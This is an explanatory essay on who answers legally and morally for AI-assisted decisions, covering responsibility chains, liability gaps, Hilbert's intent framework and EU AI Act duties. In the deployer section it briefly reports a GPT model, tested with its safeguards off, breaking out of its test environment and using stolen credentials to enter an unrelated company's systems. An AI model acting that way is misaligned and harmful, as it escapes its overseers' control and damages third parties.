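# Human-in-the-loop as distributed accountability: who answers for an AI-assisted decision, and how courts can trace a failure

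## What does it mean to split responsibility for an AI-assisted decision?

Public authorities and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a medical referral. Several people and organisations shape each decision, and when one goes wrong, the person it harms may not know which of them owes her an explanation or compensation. In a hypothetical case, a computer system gives a woman who receives a housing benefit a high risk score for fraud. An official approves the recommendation to stop her payments, and she falls behind on her rent. The score was wrong because a data file listed one of her wage payments twice, so she appeared to earn more than she did.

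Five parties contributed to that outcome, and together they form a chain:

- The data collector gathers, labels or supplies the data. Here a payroll-data firm supplied the file with the duplicate wage.
- The developer builds the system and makes it available (the EU's AI Act says "provider"). A software company trained the scoring model and never tested how it handled duplicate entries.
- The deployer uses the system on real cases. The benefits agency bought the model, chose the score that triggers a recommendation to stop payment, and set its officials' workload.
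- The reviewer checks an output before or after it takes effect. The official saw the score and approved the stop without opening the woman's payslips.
- The authorising institution permits the use of the system, or the particular act. Here a minister approved the programme; elsewhere it might be a legislature, a company board, a regulator or a judge who issues a warrant.

Under distributed accountability, each of the five answers for the step it controlled. Under the alternative, one party chosen in advance must compensate the woman, no matter who was at fault. That party may then recover the money from the others, a right lawyers call recourse.

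### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

Most people use "human in the loop" to mean someone like the official in the example, one person who must review or approve the system's output or who can override it. *Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), applies the term to people who work with algorithms on decisions that affect lives, from drone strikes to cancer diagnosis. In the United States, policymakers are making this reviewer their default safeguard. According to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), they reason that accountability survives as long as the system only assists and a person reviews the output. Spatola doubts this. In Spatola's own research, the use of tools that gave direct answers was associated with growing reliance, and people who had come to rely on them missed even obvious errors.

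The wider meaning covers everyone who makes decisions over the AI lifecycle, from setting a system's purpose and collecting data, through training and testing, to deployment, use, monitoring and withdrawal. This is the sense in which human-in-the-loop is a form of distributed accountability. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports on work by the communication scholar Martin Hilbert, who describes every AI system as the product of a chain of deliberate human choices. Ulgen's *A 'Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach' to Legal Responsibility for AI* makes a similar legal proposal, under which designers, programmers, manufacturers, operators and owners could each be answerable for their own stage.

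Identifying the humans at each stage still leaves open which of them must do what. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends a deployment record that sets out, for every stage, who owns each requirement, who may alter scores or filters, who signs off external actions and how a candidate can dispute the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a similar "responsibility map" for automated laboratories, and warns that a nominal approver at the end of an automated process can create an illusion of accountability. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) focuses on the victim, who must know where to take the complaint however many organisations share the liability. These are all proposals for good record-keeping, and a benefits agency could follow every one of them without the woman learning who owes her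 the rent.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often confuse responsibility with liability. Here, responsibility means a duty to look after a task. It exists before anything goes wrong, so the official was responsible for checking files from the day she started the job.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Under this definition, an actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. Anyone setting up such an arrangement must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. In the case of the stopped benefit, the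 forum could be the woman, her lawyer, a journalist, an elected official or a regulator.

Legal liability is a duty to bear the legal consequences of harm, usually by paying compensation. Either liability or accountability can exist without the other. For example, a minister may have to explain a failed programme to parliament but pay nothing. A company may have to pay for certain accidents even if it was not careless, because the law assigns it that cost.

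*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) shows how an arrangement can produce answers without accountability. In its hypothetical example, a public-sector personnel officer uses software that rates job applicants. She was poorly trained and does not know that the tool is unsuitable for the posts she is filling. Her managers press her to use it in every case and leave her no time for anything else. Asked for her reasons, she truthfully says that the rating looked like the fairest and most accurate method she had. That is not a satisfactory reason, but it is the only one she can give. The rejected applicant may have a right to an explanation from the personnel department but not from the officer's boss or the software's maker, who know more. Loi and Spielkamp add that blaming or sanctioning the officer would not achieve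 accountability either.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a reviewer's approval does not move accountability from the organisation to the reviewer. Its example is a reviewer who approves three hundred proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans, some of which freeze customers' accounts. Human oversight under the AI Act is a control that the deployer has to put in place. Accountability under EU and Indian data protection law stays with the organisation in charge of the data, so the lender answers for the frozen accounts. The book offers this as a proposition, since no court has yet apportioned responsibility between the party an AI agent works for and the person who reviews its output.

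### Many hands, and three other barriers

It was already hard to find the right person to blame for a decision before AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible, which he called "the problem of many hands." Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, blaming the most senior official or blaming the group as a whole, and preferred to ask what each official caused and willed.

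In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified the same problem in computing and listed it as the first of four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues later restated all four for machine learning, where a system derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

Nissenbaum describes the problem of many hands at four levels. No single person in a software company makes all the development decisions. Separate teams write separate modules and borrow others from outside. Programs depend on other programs. Hardware can also fail, and investigators may struggle to tell its faults from the code's. Machine learning involves still more people. One group frames the problem and picks the dataset, another chooses the type of model, a third runs the training many times and keeps the version that scores best on some measure, and a fourth monitors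 the system in use. Bias can enter with the dataset and grow when the developers select a model. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model that a large company has already trained, which was itself the work of many people. If that company never stated what the model was suitable for, it may bear some of the blame for a bad use. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address, and much of the case for the chain depends on their being right.

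Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a fact of nature for which nobody is to blame. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because its models do err at a predictable rate. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94% accuracy. Its developers can describe any missed cancer as an expected error, even though a person decided that 94% was good enough.

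The third barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a causal part but has no intentions. With modern systems, people can also blame chance. Changing only the order in which a tumour-detection model receives its training examples can alter how well it performs, so developers can attribute a missed tumour to randomness.

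The last item on the list is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products, but their licences disclaim responsibility for what the products do. AI vendors now cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Some manufacturers also blame the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving feature.

How responsibility is divided can change. Researchers mostly came to expect developers to find and correct discriminatory outputs, rather than dismissing them as one more bug. But that was a change in professional expectations, and a claimant in court needs a legal rule.

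### Liability gaps

A liability gap, as three Leiden scholars use the term, is a mismatch between who is liable in law and who is morally responsible. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, distinguish four types:

- No one is liable. A self-learning drone swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft and crashes into someone on the ground. The operator could not influence the manoeuvre, and the manufacturer's product did what it was supposed to do.
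- The wrong actor is liable, typically the human operator closest to the event, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.
- More than one actor is liable, but each points at the others until all of them escape, or they end up with shares out of proportion to their parts.
- Several legal regimes compete, and each actor shelters behind the one that suits it. A developer may comply with every rule at home while its system does harm in a country where the victim cannot reach it.

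A victim can go uncompensated without there being a gap. If lightning strikes a walker, the walker bears the loss, and few people would say the law had failed. Custers and colleagues argue that the drone is different because people chose to launch it and may have increased the danger by doing so. The benefits agency made the same kind of choice when it switched on its scoring system.

There is still disagreement about how common the first type is. The Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, warned in a July 2025 discussion paper of cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm from an AI system, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. A year later, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce found that existing law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law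 already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The Taskforce is an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Taskforce considered only private law and unintended harm, as LawtechUK's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* specifies. A legal ground for a claim is also of little use to a claimant who cannot prove the facts. Cases in which nobody could be liable even in principle are probably rarer than cases in which someone is liable but the victim cannot show who.

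### The legal tools

The ordinary route to compensation is negligence, a form of fault-based liability. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by acting carelessly, and caused damage as a result. To judge carelessness, American courts often use the Learned Hand formula, which JOLT Digest, an online companion to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, gives as B < P × L. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose that opening the payslips costs the agency £5 a file, that one unchecked stop in fifty is wrong, and that a wrong stop costs the claimant £1,000. The expected loss is £20 a file, so skipping the £5 check is negligent under the formula. A real claimant might still fail to establish a duty of care, since courts do not always accept that a public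 body owes her one.

Product liability is strict, meaning that the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI, the claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, though courts may presume some of this in defined circumstances. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* that such a claim does not cover a hospital that uses a sound triage model negligently, without training its staff or testing the model on its own patients. The EU has no common rule for that kind of fault, so patients have to rely on national law. The AI Act aims to prevent harm and does not compensate for it, and the European Commission listed its proposal on fault-based AI claims for withdrawal in 2025.

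Under vicarious liability, an employer also answers for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. The woman can therefore sue the agency over the official's carelessness, and the agency usually has more money than the official. Some duties, called "non-delegable" duties, also stay with an organisation when it hands the work to a contractor. The Taskforce expanded its treatment of these duties in its final statement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

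Because a public body stopped the payments, she can also seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful. Public decision-makers must follow proper procedures and consider only relevant factors. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Law Commission worries that nobody can show they did so without knowing which factors went into the system's output. Burges Salmon's *Future law reform* notes that the Commission's programme of work describes judicial review as "not well-suited" to automated decisions. A successful review normally cancels the decision and sends it back to the agency, but it does not by itself bring damages.

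The chain causes the most trouble when courts assess causation. They begin with the but-for test, under which a party's conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In the benefit case, nearly everyone in the chain meets this test, and the test does not rank them. The score would have been low if the wage file had been correct. If the developer had tested for duplicates, the model could have rejected the file. If the official had opened the payslips, the payments would have continued, and if the minister had refused the programme, there would have been no score.

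A defendant in negligence is liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in its position could have foreseen. An agency that stops people's housing money can foresee unpaid rent. A payroll-data firm with thousands of customers may have a stronger argument that it could not have foreseen this, and so may the maker of a general-purpose model. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the Taskforce's conclusion that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream. If more than one defendant is liable, the court must still decide whether each pays only its own share (several liability) or the victim may collect the whole sum from any one of them (joint and several liability).

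The scoring system itself cannot be a defendant. Only humans and legal persons, such as companies, can owe compensation, and the Taskforce's analysis starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Lawmakers could change that. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025) reports that a committee of the European Parliament once suggested legal personhood for robots and AI, but the European Commission never took up the idea. It also reports that the Law Commission thinks the question may deserve discussion now, in case far more advanced systems arrive soon.

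Ulgen opposes the change. Companies are legal persons too, but they can act in law only because people work in them and represent them. An AI system has no moral agency, sanctions would not affect it, and existing people and companies are behind every harm it causes. A practical objection is that a program owns nothing, so the woman could collect on a judgment against it only if the law made someone in the chain fund or insure the program.

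## Who controls what between data collection and the final decision?

All five parties in the benefit case could have prevented the wrongful stop, but some could have done it far more cheaply than others. If the system recommends 10,000 stops a year and it costs £5 a file for officials to open the payslips, checking every case costs the agency £50,000 a year. The software company might pay a programmer a one-off £2,000 to write a test that rejects duplicate wage entries. Economists who study accident law call the party with the cheapest precaution the "cheapest cost avoider", and many would give that party the duty to take the precaution. The cheapest cost avoider depends on the kind of mistake, because the parties make different decisions and have different information.

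### The data collector

A data collector decides whom the data describe, what to record about them and how to label it. A typical failure is to leave people out. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, describe a system they are developing for doctors who treat type 2 diabetes. It predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. Staff at many clinics built up the training records over many years, and some groups of patients may barely appear in them. The developers can clean the records, but they cannot easily make up for missing patients.

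The collector is best placed to prevent this failure because the missing patients are easiest to add while staff are still collecting the data. But clinics keep records to treat their own patients and have no reason to make them representative of anyone else. It would be odd to hold a clinic liable because an engineer later trained a model on its files. Such a collector could reasonably have a duty to describe the data honestly, including how staff gathered them, who is missing and which errors are known. The payroll-data firm, by contrast, sells wage records to organisations that use them to make decisions, and it can check for duplicates once for all its customers, so it is fair to hold it responsible to them for the records' accuracy.

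### The developer

The developer decides what the system learns to predict. Often nobody can measure what matters, so the developer uses a proxy, something measurable that should vary with it. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, cites an American system that selected patients for extra care, using past healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs. But a sick person who cannot get treatment costs very little. Black patients had less access to the extra care than equally sick White patients. Tools of this type affect about 200 million people a year in the United States.

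A doctor who looks at one patient's score has almost no chance of noticing that it relies on a poor proxy for illness. The developer can compare the scores with a direct measure of illness before selling the system, so the developer should have to justify the proxy, test the system on different groups and tell customers where it fails.

The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, argues in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* that liability should fall primarily on developers, because it believes that this costs society least. The argument is persuasive when the failure comes from a bad proxy, but less so for a general-purpose model that thousands of customers use in different ways. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that a company selling such a model online often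 does not know what its customers do with it. The company could ask them, as financial firms have to, but the customers already know how they use the model.

### The deployer

The deployer decides where to use the system, on whom, with which safeguards, and at what score a person loses money. A deployer can easily go wrong by using the system for a purpose the developer never tested. For example, a tool may be accurate enough to rank files for closer review but far too inaccurate to justify stopping someone's rent money.

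A deployer can also switch off a system's built-in protections. Hilbert describes an operator who tested a GPT model's hacking ability in 2026 with its safety controls disabled. The operator told the model only to score well. The model broke out of its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter an unrelated company's systems. The campaign involved about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days.

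Only the deployer knows the setting in which it uses the system, and leaving the safeguards on takes little technical skill. Its duties should be to use the system only for the stated purpose, to test it on the deployer's own past cases before relying on it, and to monitor the results. The deployer can keep to the stated purpose only if the developer has made that purpose clear.

### The reviewer

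A reviewer decides whether to accept a particular output. An official with 200 files and a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which is not enough to open the payslips and compare them with the score. More time would help the official catch the duplicate wage, which is visible in the woman's own documents, but not a bad proxy, which shows up only when someone compares thousands of cases.

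Only a reviewer can catch some mistakes. In the diabetes example, the doctor may know which treatment the patient prefers and can disregard the prediction for that reason. A reviewer's duty should therefore cover the facts of the case in front of her and any pattern she happens to notice. The deployer sets her workload and training, so it can usually prevent a rushed review more easily than she can.

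### The authorising institution

The authorising institution decides whether anyone may use the system, and on what conditions. It fails when it approves a programme that has no legal basis. No one later in the process can repair that mistake, because even an accurate model and a careful official would still be carrying out an unlawful programme. Legal advice before the launch costs little compared with running such a programme, so the institution that gives the approval should be responsible for checking the legal basis.

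A regulator can also fail by requiring nothing. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Safety assessments were voluntary for companies at the time, and Ryan and colleagues count the lack of state and federal oversight among the causes of the crash.

### Hilbert's layers of intent

Hilbert published his framework in the journal PNAS in October 2026. It is an argument about how courts should reason, not an experiment. He has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI. His argument starts from the fact that before a machine-learning system can learn anything, a person has to choose its objective function, the measure of success that training is meant to improve. Other people then choose the data, the setting and the instructions. Hilbert concludes that every output combines human intentions, and that a court can trace them through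 five layers.

| Layer | What people decide | Whom Hilbert names | Nearest link in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Objective function | What the system tries to achieve | Investor, AI developer | Developer |
| 1: Training and alignment | Which data to select, how to design the model, which answers to reward | AI developer | Developer |
| 2: Deployment | The use, the audience, the standing instructions and the safeguards | Provider, deployer | Deployer |
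| 3: User interaction | The request that leads to a particular output | End user, consumer | Reviewer, if she also operates the system |
| 4: Duty of care | How to watch for harm and correct it | End user, consumer, operator | Reviewer and deployer |

Developers would answer for the system's capabilities and known failure modes, deployers for the use they choose and the warnings they give, and users for their instructions and what they do with the results.

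The layers do not fit the five links neatly. Data collection has no layer of its own. Hilbert counts the selection of data as part of Layer 1, which belongs to the developer, so the payroll firm that sent the duplicate wage has no place in the scheme. Neither does the minister who approved the benefits programme. Layer 3 makes most sense for chatbots, where a user types a request, but the official in the benefit case only received a score. Hilbert's investor appears in Layer 0 but is not one of the five links.

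Hilbert grades responsibility by how specific each party's intent was, since almost nobody intends the harm. He uses dice as an example. A manufacturer that makes a die with only one possible result intends that result. A manufacturer of ordinary dice chooses the odds but not the result of any single throw. If throwing the same number five times in a row would cause damage, the manufacturer did not choose that streak, but it could have worked out that streaks would happen. If it gave a clear warning, responsibility might move to the person who kept throwing.

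Hilbert puts the chance of the streak at 0.01%, which is roughly right for one number named in advance. The chance of a streak of any number is (1/6)⁴, or about 0.08%. If a million people each threw the die five times, about 770 of them would get a streak.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, generates each response by chance from an enormous number of possibilities. The company shapes the odds but does not choose the words a user will see. It can therefore foresee rare harms, though not which users will suffer them. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert calculates that this amounts to 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users.

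At each layer, a court would then ask three questions.

- Attribution: was this decision the party's own, and under what description did the party intend it? The payroll firm meant to send a wage file, but it did not mean to send the same payment twice.
- Causation: did the decision cause the harm, was that kind of harm foreseeable, and would a reasonable alternative design have reduced the risk? Duplicates are a familiar fault in data files and a simple test would have caught this one, so the software company would do badly here.
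- Apportionment: what share of the responsibility does the party bear? The share depends on the answers about attribution and causation, under the ordinary rules for comparing fault. If nobody can separate the contributions, Hilbert would apply joint and several liability.

Hilbert believes that existing law can handle most cases in this way, but he admits to four gaps.

- When one company supplies the data, a second trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it, a victim will struggle to prove how much each contributed. Hilbert suggests borrowing from the American Superfund law on toxic waste, where a polluter has to show that it should not pay. The Brighter Side of News adds that under this law one party can face the whole clean-up bill if nobody can divide the harm.
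- Victims cannot see inside the model, so they cannot show which design choice went wrong. Hilbert would have courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable type of harm, and let the company try to prove otherwise.
- Product liability law looks for a defect at the time of sale, but people modify AI systems afterwards. If a customer strips out the safeguards, Hilbert would reduce the developer's liability and increase the customer's.
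- Lawsuits take years. Public institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute can test models but cannot order a recall, while the regulators that have such powers each cover one sector. Hilbert proposes a specialised agency, partly modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

### Can a court divide fault by intent?

The framework does not produce percentages. Hilbert wants each party's share to be proportional to how far its intent shaped the output, but intent has no unit of measurement. One judge might assign 50% to the software company and 30% to the benefits agency, another might do the reverse, and both could cite Hilbert. He accepts that courts will have to set the shares by a rule, as they always have, and cannot calculate them as precise probabilities. A court also cannot give each layer a probability and multiply them, because each decision influences the later ones. The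 framework is useful as a list of decisions to investigate, but a court that has to put a number in its judgment must still rely on existing rules.

Hilbert uses "intent" to cover even things that nobody thought about. The software company never considered duplicate wages, so it had no intention concerning them. Hilbert would still hold it responsible because it meant to build and sell the system and should have known that such errors occur. But "should have known" is the standard for negligence, not intent. He quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote that people intend the means they choose to reach their ends, but a test that the company forgot is not a means it chose. His scale for civil cases even ends with strict liability, which can apply whatever the party intended or knew.

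In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) partly defend Hilbert's use of "intent". They argue that legal intent has never simply described what is in someone's mind, and that courts in contract, tort, company and criminal law infer it, impute it and sometimes invent it to allocate blame and manage risk. If Gervais and Nay are right, lawyers stretched the word long before Hilbert did. That answers the complaint about language but gives a judge little help, because the case depends on how much the company knew or should have known, and a judge can assess that without mentioning intent.

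Hilbert also claims that the chain of intent never breaks. It would break only if a system replaced its objectives with ones that did not come from any human, and he says no existing system can do this. But if intent is present behind every output, its presence cannot distinguish cases where someone should be liable from cases where no one should. People also gave an objective to the self-learning drone that swerved to avoid a plane and hit a bystander. Tracing that objective to its author does not settle the hard question of whether anyone could have foreseen the manoeuvre.

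### One company in several roles

Cobbe and colleagues explain that many organisations using commercial AI never receive a copy of the model. They send data over the internet to a provider's computers and get a result back, so the provider still controls the model while the customer is deploying it. Commercial AI therefore often departs from the sequence that five links or five layers suggest, in which one party finishes its work and hands it to the next.

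A large cloud company can appear at several points in the same chain. Cobbe and colleagues describe a case where one company runs the servers for another firm's AI service, supplies its own AI service to a third firm, and hosts the finished application. A deployer can also be a data collector, because providers may use the data that customers send them to improve their models. The benefits agency would have both roles if the software company had trained the scoring model on the agency's past decisions.

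The parties may also change from one use to the next. A camera system might send its video to one company to detect faces. If that company finds a face, the system might ask a second company to identify it and then alert a third. An investigator may not know who took part until the system has produced its result.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party cannot see the rest of the chain. A firm normally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. Faults, however, can pass along the whole chain. Some companies have sold universities exam-monitoring software built on Amazon's facial recognition service. If a recognition service works badly for some groups of students, the monitoring software will have the same problem. Neither the university nor the software firm may know where the problem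 came from, and the party that could fix it most cheaply may not know it exists.

The developer does not know how the model will be used, the deployer does not know how it was built, and often nobody knows enough about both to assess the risk. This is a serious difficulty for distributed accountability, because a party can hardly answer for risks it cannot see. Contracts add to the problem, because smaller customers cannot negotiate the standard terms in which large providers disclaim liability. Cobbe and colleagues discuss tracking how data move between companies and requiring providers to find out who their customers are, but they offer no ready solution. They also caution against spreading responsibility too widely, since some firms supply only background services that make no real difference to the outcome. Dividing duties by what each party controls will work only if the parties must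 also inform one another.

### Mapping responsibilities before an accident

Ryan and colleagues, a group of safety engineers, philosophers and lawyers mainly at the University of York, have a method for finding badly assigned tasks before anyone gets hurt. They separate four senses of responsibility: the duty to look after a task, legal liability, causal responsibility (contributing to an outcome) and moral responsibility (deserving blame or praise). They write each relationship as "Actor(A) is responsible for Occurrence(O)" and state which sense applies. An occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission.

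A team of specialists first draws a diagram of the actors, their tasks and the resources that pass between them, such as a dataset or a warning. It then uses a list of prompts to check whether any task is missing, late, duplicated, only partly done, or assigned to someone who is overloaded or the wrong person for it. In the benefit case, the team would find that no one was assigned to test for duplicates and that the official had too many files.

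Ryan and colleagues applied the method to the Tempe crash, using the official accident report and other published material. The car's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, and each time it lost the record of her path, so it warned the safety driver too late. The driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was distracted. Uber had deactivated an automatic braking system, analysed the risks poorly and done little to check that its drivers stayed alert. Ryan and colleagues list seven findings that contributed to the crash, of which four concern Uber, one the driver, one the pedestrian and one the regulators. Only the driver was convicted, after pleading guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family, so no court ruled on its civil liability.

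The diabetes system was harder to analyse because nothing had gone wrong yet. The team traced a possible fault from incomplete training records to a misleading prediction and then to the wrong treatment. A developer who had failed to check the data would have contributed to the error, but other people would probably hold the doctor to account. The team also noticed that many of its own remedies relied on the doctor to talk to the patient, study the system's explanation and trust her clinical expertise, so a tool meant to support doctors could leave them with more of the risk.

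Ryan and colleagues' method has no firm criteria for deciding who deserves blame, and it does not measure how large or how likely each causal contribution is. The Tempe analysis was done with hindsight, and the diabetes analysis has so far been checked mainly through review by other experts. A court could use such a diagram to see who had accepted a task before the accident, which is often the first thing the parties dispute, but not to divide damages.

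### Duties by role in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a similar division of tasks. Its strictest general rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits, so the agency's scoring system would count as high-risk.

Most of the duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, lists them: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 10, a provider that trains a model must use training, validation and testing data that meet the Act's quality criteria.

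The data collector has no equivalent duty. The provider must have a written agreement with companies that supply it with models, tools, services, components or processes, and the agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. The list does not mention data, though a firm that labels data could count as supplying a service. Article 10 also does not cover the duplicate wage, because the error was in the data that the agency fed into a finished system, not in the training data. Under Article 26, a deployer that controls such input data must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. Data with one wrong entry can still pass that test, so the woman would do better to rely on EU data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate.

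Providers and deployers share the work of human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to over-trust a machine), override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if the system presents a serious risk. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most systems of this kind. The official who reviews the files has no separate duty under these articles.

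A deployer can become a provider, with all the duties that this brings. Under Article 25, this happens in three situations:

- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by using a general-purpose chatbot to decide benefit claims.

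Cobbe and colleagues argued that, under an earlier version of this rule in the draft Act, a customer who changed the purpose would have to vouch for training and testing it had never seen, while the company that did the work would escape responsibility. The current text partly meets the objection. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The amendment also introduced fines for providers that do not cooperate. But an original provider can avoid this duty to cooperate by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A large provider can include that statement in its standard terms, and a customer that ignores it would face the problem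 Cobbe and colleagues described.

Since 2 December 2026, the same amendment has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with different rules for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the ban if it designs a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable precautions. A deployer breaks it only if it uses the system in order to make such images. Much as Hilbert proposes, the developer answers for the risks it could foresee and the user for what it set out to do.

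The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in certain fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among these fields. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment also weakened a duty already in force. Providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

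Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. If the benefits agency started using its scoring system today and the design stayed the same, it could wait until then to comply.

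## Does a human reviewer carry responsibility or only absorb blame?

The EU AI Act gives no separate duty to the official who approved the stopped benefit, but she can still be blamed. Her name is on the decision, and the woman who fell behind on her rent may not know of anyone else to complain about. If the woman wins a negligence claim, the agency will usually pay. The official is more likely to lose her job or reputation, and human operators in other fields have faced prosecution. Whether this is fair depends on what she could have done about the error.

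### What a reviewer can add

Like the doctor in the diabetes example, a reviewer may know facts that are missing from the system's data. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can disregard that estimate. The benefits official could have learned such facts from a phone call.

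A human reviewer can also use discretion. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is mostly critical of human review but explains why people want it. Judges, social workers and benefits officials have to treat everyone alike and also respond to individual circumstances, and these aims conflict. A program applies its rules even to a case its designers never imagined, whereas a person can notice that the case is unusual and decide it differently.

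Finally, the affected person can talk to a reviewer, who can give reasons, listen to an objection and change her mind. Without those reasons, the affected person can hardly contest the decision. Crootof and colleagues cite research by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people considered legal decisions less legitimate as the involvement of AI increased. But a reviewer who does not understand an output can only invent a justification for it afterwards.

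Some evidence from practice suggests that review catches errors. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong when the system acted alone, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed them. The comparison was not controlled, so the reviewed cases may have been different from the start, and 44% is still a terrible error rate. Green mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool they use.

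Catching errors is only one of the reasons for having a reviewer. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, which would look like this in the benefits office:

| Role | What the official would be there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch wrong scores, allow for individual circumstances and counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give claimants reasons |
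| Dignitary | Make sure that a person considers each claimant's case |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome, legally or morally |
| Stand-in | Show that the agency has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that automation would otherwise remove |
| Interface | Connect claimants with the system |

Policymakers rarely specify which of these roles they want a reviewer to fill. An official might be excellent at explaining decisions to claimants and still miss every duplicate wage. If the agency hired and trained her to explain decisions, it would be unfair to blame her afterwards for being a poor auditor.

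### How operators come to take the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, and this protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's main examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup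 pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission recommended better control rooms but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without the human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had known about problems with the pipe for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor, and the designers had left out the gauge that would have shown the operators their mistake.

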